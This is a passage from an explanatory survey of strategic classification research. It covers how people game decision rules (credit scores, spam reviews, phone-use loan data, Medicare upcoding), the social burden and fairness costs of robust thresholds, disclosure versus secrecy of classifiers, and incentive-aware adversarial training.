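In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to each possible input. The cost of moving to a higher-cost input is the difference between the two, and moving to a lower-cost input costs nothing. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to appear to have 100 must pay for 50 more.

Suppose a lender uses salary and savings, and overstating them costs 2 per unit for salary and 1 per unit for savings. An applicant who overstates savings by 2 units and understates salary by 1 unit pays nothing, because the two changes cancel out. Applicants can therefore move freely among all inputs with the same value of 2 × salary + savings, and a lender who accepts one of these inputs in effect accepts them all. This means a threshold on that sum works as well for the lender as any other rule. The costs of faking the features determine the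 weights, so the lender needs past repayments only to set the threshold.

This free exchange between features is often unrealistic. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) criticise a similar assumption in other work, arguing that students cannot raise their test scores simply by giving up extracurricular activities.

### Learning the threshold from data

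With separable costs, the decision-maker only has to find the right threshold. The algorithm by Hardt and colleagues does this from m labelled examples of unmanipulated inputs. Their version scores acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so acceptance is worth 2:

1. For each example x, compute its starting value, c₁(x).
2. Find the highest value of c₂ that this agent would pay to reach, which is at most c₁(x) + 2. Each such value is a candidate threshold.
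3. For each candidate, predict which agents would end up accepted, and count how often this disagrees with the correct labels.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

For the lender with one credit score, the candidates would be the training scores plus 1, and the algorithm would choose one close to 1.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the published classifier is within ε of the strategic maximum if

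2√[ln(m + 1)/m] + √[ln(2/δ)/(8m)] ≤ ε/8

This requires about 1.8 million examples when ε = 5 percent and δ = 1 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller sample may well be enough.

The guarantee holds whatever the true rule is, even if it is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. The rule's fine details don't matter because, once agents game a classifier, it accepts the same agents as some threshold on price would. However, the strategic maximum may be low. For instance, if every agent would find it worthwhile to move to any input to be accepted, the decision-maker can only accept everyone or reject everyone.

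Other kinds of cost are harder to handle. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard when the cost can be any distance metric, even if the decision-maker knows the correct label of every possible input. No algorithm can therefore solve every large instance in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Some cost functions fall between these extremes. If an agent can choose the lowest-cost of k separable ways to change an input, a second algorithm finds a near-optimal classifier, but the algorithm's running time grows roughly as mᵏ.

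### A test on spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tested the first algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and set the costs by judgement. Removing a link or a phone number loses the spammer revenue, so the researchers set that cost at 1 per unit. Writing more words does the spammer little harm, so they set that cost at 0.1. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming.

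The researchers simulated the gaming by computing each spammer's best response, and they deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs. In one set of tests, the assumed cost weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones, and the true costs included a squared-distance term that is not separable. The algorithm still outperformed the standard classifier, even when spammers were willing to make only small changes. A hybrid that mixed the standard classifier's weights into the assumed costs was even more accurate over a range of settings.

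These tests suggest that a decision-maker can benefit from a rough idea of the costs. But the simulated spammers always knew the classifier and chose the best response to it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the game predicts what real spammers do.

### The burden on qualified applicants

A threshold of 1 protects the lender at the expense of qualified applicants. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense by the social burden, which is the average cost that a qualified agent would have to pay to be accepted:

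B(f) = average, over qualified agents, of the lowest c(x, y) for which f(y) = 1

The average includes people who would decide acceptance isn't worth the cost, so the measure doesn't depend on everyone choosing a best response. The table shows how the burden and the error rate change with the lender's threshold. The last column shows the prospects of a qualified applicant who refuses to game the classifier.

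| Threshold | Lowest true score accepted | Error rate | Qualified applicants who pay | Social burden | Chance of a loan without gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 26.1% | 13.6% | 0.08 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 18.8% | 24.2% | 0.20 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 0.40 | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 18.8% | 38.3% | 0.70 | 30.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases the burden almost fivefold, and a qualified applicant who never games then has only a 50% chance of a loan. Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict between accuracy and burden is general when it costs more to reach inputs that indicate better prospects and nothing to reach worse ones. As the threshold increases, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any classifier that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one therefore imposes a larger burden.

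Applicants' spending in this example leads to no better decisions than honest reporting would. At a threshold of 1, the lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted at 0 if nobody could change a score, but 23.9 percent of applicants have paid to raise their scores, including some who will not repay their loans. Hu and colleagues proved that in some cases the decision-maker and all groups of agents would prefer manipulation to be impossible.

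### When some agents pay more than others

Suppose half of the applicants pay 1 per unit to raise their scores, and the other half pay 2 because they have less money or poorer information. The two halves are equally qualified, and the lender has to use one threshold for everyone. The most accurate threshold is 0.75, which requires a true score of at least −0.25 from low-cost applicants and 0.25 from high-cost applicants.

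The lender rejects 10.6 percent of qualified applicants with low costs and 22.7 percent of those with high costs. It accepts 22.7 percent of unqualified applicants with low costs and 10.6 percent of those with high costs. The overall error rate is 16.6 percent, only slightly above 15.9 percent, so a lender who tracks only that rate could easily overlook the difference between the two cost groups.

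Hu and colleagues found a starker version of this pattern. In their model, a true threshold τ perfectly separates qualified from unqualified members of a group. If there were only one group, the decision-maker could avoid all errors by setting the published threshold at

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1)

This is the highest score that someone exactly at τ would find worth reaching when acceptance is worth 1. With two groups, the low-cost group generally calls for a higher σ than the high-cost group, and the decision-maker's best choice lies between the two values. The classifier's only mistakes are then accepting some unqualified people from the low-cost group and rejecting some qualified people from the high-cost group. These mistakes occur even if the decision-maker knows both groups' costs exactly, because one classifier has to serve both groups.

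Milli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the social burden. If one group's costs are κ times another's and the groups' qualified members are otherwise alike, the difference between their burdens is κ − 1 times the low-cost group's burden. With costs of 1 and 2 per unit, raising the lender's threshold from 0 to 1 increases the difference from 0.08 to 0.40.

Even when costs are the same for everyone, a group bears a larger burden if its qualified members tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 US credit scores that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They then assumed that gaining one point costs every borrower the same amount. At each cost per point they tried, raising the threshold widened the difference in burden between the groups. The scores are real data, but the researchers did not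 measure what it costs borrowers to raise them.

### Reducing the burden

A decision-maker can trade some accuracy for a lower burden. In the lender example, a threshold of 0.5 halves the burden compared with a threshold of 1 and adds 2.9 percentage points to the error rate. Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a point between ignoring gaming and maximising accuracy. After a disaster, for example, an aid organisation should not make people go to great expense to prove their need, but it must also avoid losing its supplies to people who game the system. Milli and colleagues also suggest dropping features that are expensive for applicants and add little accuracy, such as an entrance exam that costs hundreds of dollars.

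A compromise can also be stable, because every threshold from 0.5 to 1 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. At a threshold of 0, most of the applicants in the spike are unqualified, so a lender who noticed the spike would want to reject them. At 0.5, exactly half are qualified, and the lender no longer gains by rejecting them. Milli and colleagues proved that such a range of equilibria exists under fairly general conditions, and that its lower end imposes the smallest burden.

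They add that people take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's recommendations. A decision-maker could therefore start with a low threshold and raise it gradually.

Developers can also account for social outcomes during training. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term to the training objective that lets the decision-maker control how much accuracy to give up for better social outcomes. In a worked example, *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) adjusts the decision-maker's preferences so that it admits more qualified people. This reduced both unfairness and manipulation, and the decision-maker lost only a little utility.

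Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with higher costs can backfire. In their example, scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The high-cost group's true threshold is 0.3 and the low-cost group's is 0.4. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker's best published threshold is about 0.398, which classifies the high-cost group perfectly but accepts some unqualified members of the low-cost group.

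The decision-maker then offers to pay about 44 percent of the high-cost group's manipulation costs. Since these applicants can now reach higher scores, the decision-maker raises the threshold to about 0.546, which keeps out the unqualified members of the low-cost group. The higher threshold also excludes high-cost applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.348, all of whom are qualified. Those who are still accepted may spend more, even with the subsidy. An applicant with a true score of 0.35 spends 0.99 with the subsidy, compared with 0.47 without it. The decision-maker gains from the subsidy, but nobody in either group is better off.

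Hu and colleagues point out that subsidies do not always have this effect. A decision-maker can avoid it by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy, so that the savings go to the applicants.

The objection is also somewhat weaker when the effort has real value. Milli and colleagues accept that a burden on qualified people may be justified if the same classifier leads unqualified people to improve. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies classifiers meant to penalise gaming and encourage improvement among agents who can do either. But access to improvement can be as unequal as access to gaming. Hu and colleagues warn that unequal access to improvement may be even more troubling, because the resulting differences between groups can appear to justify unequal decisions.

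## When costs, goals or the classifier are unknown

The lender could find its best threshold only because it knew that raising a score cost every applicant 1 per unit. Suppose it publishes a threshold of 1 on that basis. If the real cost is 2 per unit, applicants raise their scores by at most 0.5, and the error rate is 18.8 percent instead of 15.9. If the real cost is 0.5, they raise their scores by up to 2, and the error rate is 26.1 percent. The calculation also depended on applicants knowing the threshold and the lender knowing what they wanted.

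### Learning without knowing who can change what

A decision-maker who doesn't know what each change costs an agent may still be able to learn from how agents respond. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) replaces the cost function with a manipulation set, which contains every input that a particular agent could submit. If changing a score costs 1 per unit, a loan applicant's set contains all scores within 1 unit of the true one. A set like this, containing everything within some radius, is called a ball. The radius can differ between agents, and the decision-maker never learns it.

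Agents arrive one at a time. The decision-maker publishes a rule from a list of N candidates, one of which makes no mistakes once agents respond to it. An agent the rule would reject moves to the nearest accepted input in their set, or stays put if there is none. The decision-maker then learns what the correct decision was.

If nobody could change an input, the decision-maker could follow the majority of the remaining candidates and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake would remove at least half of them, so 1,024 candidates would lead to at most 10 mistakes. Shao and colleagues' algorithm, Strategic Halving, achieves the same limit when agents manipulate:

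1. For each remaining rule, it measures the distance from the agent's true input to the nearest input that the rule accepts.
2. It publishes the rule with the median distance.
3. If that rule rejects a qualified agent, it discards the rule and all others at the same distance or farther. The agent could not reach them, and the right rule would have accepted the agent.
4. If the rule accepts an unqualified agent, it discards the rule and all others at the same distance or nearer.

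The algorithm works without the radius, but it needs the agent's true input before it publishes a rule. Shao and colleagues give the example of a teacher who knows the students' abilities from class and then sets a take-home assignment that they might get help with.

Without that knowledge, the number of mistakes can be far larger. Suppose a job applicant might hold any one of 1,024 certificates, and each possible rule accepts exactly one of them. An employer announces that it will accept certificate 7. The next applicant holds certificate 7, can't change it and is unqualified. The employer has made a mistake and eliminated only one rule. If this happens after every announcement, it makes 1,023 mistakes. An employer who had seen each applicant's certificate first would have announced a different one and avoided the mistake.

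The table shows how the results depend on what the decision-maker observes. The last column is for agents that come from a fixed population instead of the worst possible sequence, and ε is the error rate the decision-maker will tolerate. The entries omit constants and smaller factors.

| What the decision-maker observes | Mistakes in the worst sequence | Agents needed to learn a good rule |
|---|---|---|
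| True input before publishing, changed input afterwards | log N | log N / ε |
| Both inputs, but only afterwards | N | at most (log N)² / ε |
| Changed input only | N | N / ε for methods that learn only from mistakes; the best possible is unknown |
| Neither input | N | N / ε |

In the second case, a decision-maker who chooses rules at random can still make N − 1 mistakes, but even the worst sequence needs roughly N² agents to cause them. The favourable figure in the last column of that row holds only if the final rule can combine two candidates, accepting whatever either one accepts. Any method that must pick a single candidate needs a number of agents proportional to N.

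If manipulation sets are not balls, the problem is as hard as in the last row even when the decision-maker observes everything. For example, one applicant might be able to change jobs but not savings, while another can do the reverse. The decision-maker then can no longer use distance to tell which other rules an agent could have satisfied.

The lender with one credit score has an easy version of this problem. A qualified applicant who can't reach a threshold of 0.8 can't reach 0.9 either, so the lender can discard half of the candidate thresholds after each mistake without seeing anyone's true score. But these guarantees assume that some rule makes no mistakes, which is false here because the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants overlap.

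### Manipulation graphs

A manipulation graph represents each possible input as a node, with an arrow from one node to another if an agent with the first input can submit the second. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study how much harder learning becomes when each input has at most k such alternatives. Their results also cover infinite families of rules, provided the family can be learned when agents don't manipulate their inputs.

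A decision-maker who knows the graph and faces agents from a fixed population needs about d log k / ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the classifier family and k is the maximum number of alternatives available to an agent. Ordinary learning needs about d / ε. The extra factor of log k only triples when k rises from 10 to 1,000.

Timing matters more when the decision-maker has to make real decisions while it learns. Let D be the most mistakes that any sequence could force in ordinary learning, and let k be the number of alternatives an agent has. With manipulation, the limit on mistakes is about D log k if the decision-maker sees the true input before choosing a rule, and about Dk if it does not. Going from 10 alternatives to 1,000 multiplies the second limit by 100. That limit is higher because the decision-maker must publish a rule for everyone who might turn up, instead of choosing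 one with a particular agent in mind.

This disadvantage disappears during a separate training period. Cohen and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can accept or reject everyone for a while, which gives agents no reason to change their inputs. A lender could collect honest applications this way, but approving everyone would be expensive, and if the lender rejected everyone, it would not learn who repays.

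The graph may also be unknown. Cohen and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has a list of M possible graphs and sees both the true and the changed input. Each agent reveals only one arrow, the change they made, so a graph in which everyone can do anything would fit all the evidence. The algorithm therefore looks for a graph and a rule that together fit the data, choosing the graph that gives agents the fewest alternatives. It needs about (d log k + k log M) / ε examples. This again assumes that some combination of rule and graph is exactly right. If none is, the error may be up to k times that of the best combination.

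### Measuring costs in Kenya

Another way to deal with unknown costs is to pay people to manipulate their inputs and measure how much they do. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) did this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there set loan limits using records of customers' phone use, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded similar data and paid users based on that data.

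They assumed that each further change is harder than the last. Suppose that the first extra phone call is worth 1 shilling of trouble, the second 2 shillings, and so on. Someone whom the app pays 10 shillings per call will then make about 10 extra calls. In general, the best response is

changed behaviour = normal behaviour + C⁻¹β

Here β lists how much the rule rewards each behaviour, and C is a matrix of the costs of changing behaviour, including how one change can make another easier or harder. C can differ between people because some are better at gaming the rule than others.

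To estimate C, the researchers randomly assigned participants each week either to a control group or to a rule that paid them for changing one behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and texts were easier to change than calls. The variability of call lengths was harder to change than the average length.

The researchers then trained decision rules that took these costs into account. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that best predict the outcome from people's normal behaviour. The new method chooses the weights that would predict it best after people respond to those same weights:

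β = the weights that minimise the average of [y − β₀ − β·(normal behaviour + C⁻¹β)]²

The rule puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. Gaming makes its predictions less accurate because people shift their behaviour by different amounts. If everyone were equally good at gaming, the shifts would be the same and the rule could subtract them.

In the final test, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Only some participants received details of the decision rule. Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by an average of 23 percent and that of the new method by about 8 percent.

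This is stronger evidence than the earlier simulations of spammers, because real people chose how to respond. But they were study participants who earned small rewards for resembling a type of person and had no loan at stake. The method also does not cover people who genuinely change. The paper's later revisions, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), may have different final estimates.

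Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the effect of wrong cost estimates. They chose an example in which standard methods do badly because the most informative behaviour is also the easiest to change. The table shows the average squared error.

| Decision rule | Nobody manipulates | Everyone responds to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| The same, retrained once on the new behaviour | 3.3 | 626 |
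| The same, retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| The same, retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| New method with the correct costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| New method with incorrect costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| The same, retrained twice | 10.7 | 2.5 |

The incorrect costs were twice as high as the real ones and ignored links between behaviours. Even so, the rule avoided the severe early errors of ordinary retraining, and two rounds of retraining removed most of the remaining error. A rough measurement of costs could therefore be a good starting point for a decision-maker who expects to update the rule. Retraining also needs data from earlier rounds, because in this example a decision-maker who used only the latest round never settled on a rule.

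### Keeping the classifier secret

Björkegren and colleagues interpret the 8 percent as an upper limit on the loss from disclosure in their setting. Many institutions hide their rules to avoid such a loss. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), agents can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, much as students know last year's admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is close to 0, they consider almost only the most recent past rule, and if it is close to 1, they weigh all past rules almost equally.

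Keeping its threshold secret can hurt a lender. Suppose last year's threshold was 0 and the lender secretly raises it to 1. Applicants with true scores between −1 and 0 move to 0, which is no longer high enough. Those between 0 and 1 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender approves only applicants with true scores of 1 or more, so it rejects half of the qualified applicants. Its error rate is 26.1 percent, compared with 15.9 percent if it had published the new threshold.

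Shao and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes, depending on the situation, by about 1/(1 − γ) or by the largest number of true inputs that agents can turn into the same submitted input. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. The second arises because agents who misjudge the rule may change their inputs and still be rejected. When agents know the rule, those who can't satisfy it leave their inputs unchanged, so a rejected input is a true one and the decision-maker can learn from it. When agents have to guess the rule, a rejected input might have come from many different true ones.

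These results apply to decision-makers who are still learning the right rule and do not choose rules at random, so they don't show that secrecy always backfires. If the lender knew that everyone would respond to last year's threshold of 0, it could secretly use 0.01, which would reject everyone who had moved to 0 and give an error rate of about 15.9 percent. The approved applicants would have paid nothing, but about 14 percent of qualified applicants would have paid to reach 0 and still been rejected. The secret threshold would also stop working once applicants began to aim a little higher.

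### Announcing several possible classifiers

A decision-maker can partly disclose its classifier by announcing a set of possible classifiers and saying that it will use one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a company whose job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. Those who are already good at both have an advantage, and the others may find the preparation too much work.

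In their model, agents prepare for the worst. If Γ is the announced set, the best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises [the lowest value of g · h(y) over all h in Γ] − c(x, y)

As before, g is the value of acceptance and c is the manipulation cost. An agent changes an input only if every classifier in the set would accept the result. The decision-maker then applies the true classifier, which accepts agents whose original input already satisfies it and agents who could satisfy every classifier in the set at a cost of at most g.

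For the lender with one score, suppose the true threshold is 0 but the lender announces that it will be either 0 or 3. Applicants with true scores below 2 can't afford to reach 3, so they change nothing. The lender accepts everyone at 0 or above, with an error rate of 15.9 percent. Only the 7 percent of applicants between 2 and 3 pay to raise their scores, compared with 23.9 percent under a published threshold of 1, and they would have been accepted without paying. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that uncertainty about a threshold alone can never raise accuracy above the best achievable under honest reporting, which here means an error rate of 15.9 percent.

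Ambiguity can do better than that when there are several features. A single linear classifier divides applicants with a straight line. The inputs that several such classifiers all accept form a region with corners, and only applicants near that region will change their features to enter it. Their responses can therefore separate applicants along a boundary that a single linear classifier could not draw.

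Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on artificial data with two features, in which no straight line separated the qualified agents from the unqualified ones. The accuracy figures take agents' responses into account:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier that ignores manipulation | 62.9% |
| Strategic classifier, fully disclosed | 88.4% |
| Two possible classifiers announced | 94.5% |
| Three possible classifiers announced | 99.2% |

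The first method erred by accepting unqualified agents who gamed it, and the second by rejecting qualified ones. Announcing three classifiers nearly eliminated both kinds of error. But the researchers had built the data from three linear conditions, and the method recovered a version of each, so the test shows how well ambiguity can work in an ideal case.

Another experiment used employment records from Alabama with simulated responses. When the method chose the classifier and the announced range of weights together, accuracy rose with the amount of ambiguity allowed, then levelled off. Adding ambiguity to a classifier already trained for full disclosure soon reduced accuracy to 50 percent, no better than guessing. A decision-maker therefore can't make an existing system more accurate just by being vague about it.

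The results depend on agents trusting that the true classifier is in the announced set, taking every other member seriously enough to guard against it, and valuing certainty over good odds. If the announced thresholds are 0 and 3, an applicant with a true score of −0.5 can reach 0 at a cost of 0.5, and gains on average by doing so if they think 0 is more than 50 percent likely to be the true threshold. If all applicants were convinced that the threshold was 0, the error rate would return to 26.1 percent.

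The lender could find it hard to maintain this uncertainty over several years, since applicants would notice if it always used 0. To make the threat of 3 credible, it might sometimes have to use 3, which would reject 84 percent of qualified applicants.

An unrestricted decision-maker could announce a classifier together with its opposite. No input would satisfy both, so nobody would change anything. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator, who might limit the number of possible classifiers or how far they differ. For a given classifier, enlarging the set of possible classifiers cannot reduce the social burden. In one experiment where the method could also choose a different classifier, the burden first fell as the set grew and then rose moderately.

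### When the defender roughly knows the goal

Strategic classification usually assumes that every agent wants acceptance, while research on adversarial examples assumes an opponent who wants any mistake. The lender's robust risk was 50 percent against an adversary who can move scores by up to 1 unit in either direction. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold that keeps out more unqualified applicants also lets the adversary get more qualified ones rejected. If applicants only want loans, the best threshold lowers the error rate to 15.9 percent.

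Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, apply this idea to image classifiers with many possible labels. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic may gain from making a stop sign look like a yield sign, but gain little from some other mistakes. Ordinary adversarial training protects against all of them. It repeatedly finds the permitted change δ that does the most damage to each training image and trains the classifier f on the result:

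f = the classifier that minimises the average of [the largest loss ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) over all permitted δ]

Ehrenberg and colleagues instead give the opponent a utility u(y, ŷ), which is the gain from having an image of class y labelled ŷ. The defender lists the utilities that seem plausible, U, and trains against the worst of them:

f = the classifier that minimises [the largest average of ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ)) over all u in U]

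where δᵤ is the permitted change that gives an opponent with utility u the most. If U contains every possible utility, this is the same as adversarial training. If it contains only an opponent who gains nothing from any attack, it is ordinary training. A defender can choose anything in between.

The experiments included the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. One type of opponent wanted mistakes within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and another wanted mistakes across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that VGG, a type of neural network, labelled correctly.

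| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks within a category | Attacks across categories | Attacks seeking any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 67.7 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Expects attacks within a category | 72.2 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 33.7 |
| Expects attacks across categories | 80.3 | 23.8 | 69.8 | 25.0 |

A defender who correctly expected attacks across categories gained 13 percentage points over adversarial training, and almost as much on unaltered images. A defender who correctly expected attacks within a category gained only 4.5 points. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that adversarial attacks tend to stay within a category, so adversarial training already concentrates on within-category attacks.

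The classifier designed for attacks across categories did much worse than adversarial training when that guess was wrong and the attacks stayed within one category, getting 23.8 percent right compared with 46.4 percent. The accuracies in the last column are probably too high. An attacker who accepts any mistake should do at least as much damage as a more selective one, but accuracy was 25.0 percent under the attack that accepted any mistake and 23.8 percent under the selective one.

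These figures suggest how confident a defender should be about the opponent's goal before training for it. If the opponent is sure to attack in one of the two ways, training for attacks across categories gives higher average accuracy than adversarial training only if those attacks are more than about 63 percent likely. For attacks within a category, the threshold is about 65 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if many inputs were unaltered, because training for a specific goal gives better accuracy on unaltered images.

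Defenders who are unsure of an opponent's goals can also hedge by training against the assumed goals only part of the time and against random ones otherwise. In another experiment, the opponent wanted each class to receive one particular label. Always training against the correct target labels improved accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 points over adversarial training, depending on how hard the opponent was to resist. A correct assumption still gave some advantage when the targets were random 80 percent of the time. Hedging also reduced the harm from a wrong assumption, but against the worst possible opponent the hedged classifier always did worse than one with adversarial training.

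### When some attacks pay more than others

Fraudsters also care about how much each success is worth. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) studies classifiers that use records such as payments, where the usual limits on pixel changes make little sense. There is no clear way to judge whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is an imperceptible change, but the switch has a price.

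They compare two kinds of adversary. A cost-bounded adversary has the same budget for every attack and will make any change that costs no more than ε. A utility-bounded adversary attacks only if the profit reaches some minimum τ:

gain(x*) − c(x, x*) ≥ τ

Here x is the original record and x* is the altered one. If altering the record does not affect the gain, the adversary in effect has a separate budget for each record, equal to the gain minus τ.

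Suppose a defender prepares for attacks that cost up to $250. A fraudster with no minimum profit would spend at most $200 to get a $200 payment approved, so the defence is stricter than necessary for that payment. The same fraudster would spend up to $2,000 on a $2,000 payment, and the defence may fail against any change that costs more than $250. In tests on three datasets, Kireev and colleagues found that training against adversaries with the same budget for every attack could make a classifier less robust to profit-seeking ones. Training against profit-seeking adversaries worked well against both kinds.

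This framework can also include an anomaly detector. If a fraudster expects a 10 percent chance of being detected and getting nothing, a $2,000 payment is worth $1,800 on average. A detector that misses most attacks could therefore still deter attacks with a small profit margin.

Kireev and colleagues argue that defenders need only a lower bound on costs, because a classifier that withstands an adversary with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. This works for fraud, where the defender wants every attack to fail. It is less suitable for a lender, because qualified applicants have to reach the threshold too. If the lender cautiously assumes a cost of 0.5 per unit when the real cost is 1, it will set the threshold at 2. Only applicants with true scores of 1 or more will reach it, and the error rate will be 26.1 percent, the same as if the lender had ignored gaming and left the threshold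 at 0.

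## Ranking agents by their willingness to game

A lender can start with a rough guess about manipulation costs and correct it as applicants respond. Medicare has less information, because it doesn't know what upcoding costs each insurer. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most research on strategic behaviour still assumes both sides have full information. Chang and colleagues look for the insurers most willing to game, so that auditors can start with those. They don't try to design a payment rule that withstands gaming. Medicare's audits cost $100.7 million in 2023, and they often miss fraud.

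### The gaming deterrence parameter

Suppose a certain share of an insurer's enrollees have diabetes. This share is the true rate, d*. The insurer decides what share to report, d, and chooses the value that maximises

R(d) − λ · c(d − d*)

R is the reward for reporting a given rate, and c is the cost of departing from the truth. The gaming deterrence parameter, λ, scales this cost to reflect how the insurer perceives it, so an insurer with a lower λ is more willing to game.

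An insurer's low λ can have many causes, such as skilled coders, few scruples or little fear of an audit, and the model does not distinguish between them. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), agents with the same gaming costs gamed when audits were weak and stopped when audits were strong, so λ would reflect audit strength as well as gaming costs.

The model rests on several assumptions:

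- All agents have the same R and c. They differ only in λ and in the people they serve.
- A higher reported rate always brings a larger reward, but the gain from each further increase stays the same or shrinks.
- Telling the truth costs nothing, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the one before.
- The true rate depends only on the characteristics of the people an agent serves, and the analyst sees those characteristics accurately.
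- Any difference between the reported rate and the true rate is gaming.

No agent therefore reports less than the true rate, and only an agent with an infinite λ reports it exactly. Every agent with a finite λ gains by adding some false codes, because the first few cost almost nothing. The model represents an honest insurer as an agent with a very high λ, whose gaming is too small to matter.

### Why the reported rate gives only a lower bound

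Chang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents, called insurers A and B here. The reward equals the reported rate, so R(d) = d, and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so c(x) = x². An insurer raises its reported rate until the extra cost, 2λ(d − d*), equals the extra reward, which is 1. The best response is therefore

d = d* + 1/(2λ)

Insurer A has a λ of 10 and healthy enrollees, with a true rate of 5 percent. It adds 5 percentage points and reports 10 percent. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and sicker enrollees, with a true rate of 12 percent. It adds only 1.7 points and reports 13.7 percent.

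An auditor who sees only the reported rates can't infer λ without knowing the true rate. The table shows the λ that each possible true rate would imply.

| If the true rate were | Insurer A's λ (reports 10%) | Insurer B's λ (reports 13.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3.66 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 9% | 50 | 10.7 |
| 10% | Infinite (no gaming) | 13.6 |
| 12% | Impossible | 30 |

The lowest possible value of λ corresponds to the case in which every reported diagnosis is false. There is no highest value, because every diagnosis might be true. In general,

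λ ≥ R′(d) / c′(d)

where R′ and c′ are the rates at which reward and cost increase. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on this bound without knowing more about the true rate.

Ranking insurers by their lower bounds gives the wrong order here. B's bound of 3.66 is below A's bound of 5, so B looks more willing to game, although its true λ is three times A's. The bound always falls as the reported rate rises, so this ranking matches a ranking by how many diagnoses insurers report. Auditors who used it would tend to pursue the insurers with the sickest enrollees.

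Chang and colleagues also describe a test for whether an agent exaggerates by more than a chosen amount. It requires having limits on the true rate and knowing exactly how reward and cost increase, and they doubt that anyone has this information for upcoding. An auditor who did have limits on the true rate could subtract them from the reported rate and wouldn't need λ.

### Comparing insurers on the same people

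The comparison becomes fair if both insurers report on the same people. With B's enrollees, A would report 17 percent (12 + 5), while B reports 13.7. With A's enrollees, B would report 6.7 percent (5 + 1.7), while A reports 10. A reports 3.3 points more than B in both populations, so the comparison correctly identifies A as more willing to game. Chang and colleagues prove that this works whenever their assumptions hold, because the agent with the lower λ adds more codes before the cost outweighs the reward.

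Nobody can observe what A would have reported for B's enrollees, so the analyst has to estimate it. The same problem arises in medicine, where a researcher wants to know how a patient would have fared on a different drug. Chang and colleagues borrow methods from that field and treat each agent as if it were a treatment:

1. Fit a model that predicts whether a person receives the diagnosis from the person's characteristics and the identity of their insurer.
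2. For a pair of insurers, take one set of people and predict their diagnoses twice, first as if all of them belonged to A and then as if all of them belonged to B.
3. Compare the two average rates. The insurer with the higher rate has the lower λ.
4. Repeat this for every pair and sort the insurers by the results.

The estimates don't have to be very precise, because only the direction of each difference affects the ranking. An error of less than 3.3 points cannot reverse the order of A and B. This margin also allows for insurers that misjudge their own best response. If A and B each miss it by up to 1 point, the difference between them changes by at most 2 points, so an estimation error of less than 1.3 points still cannot reverse their order.

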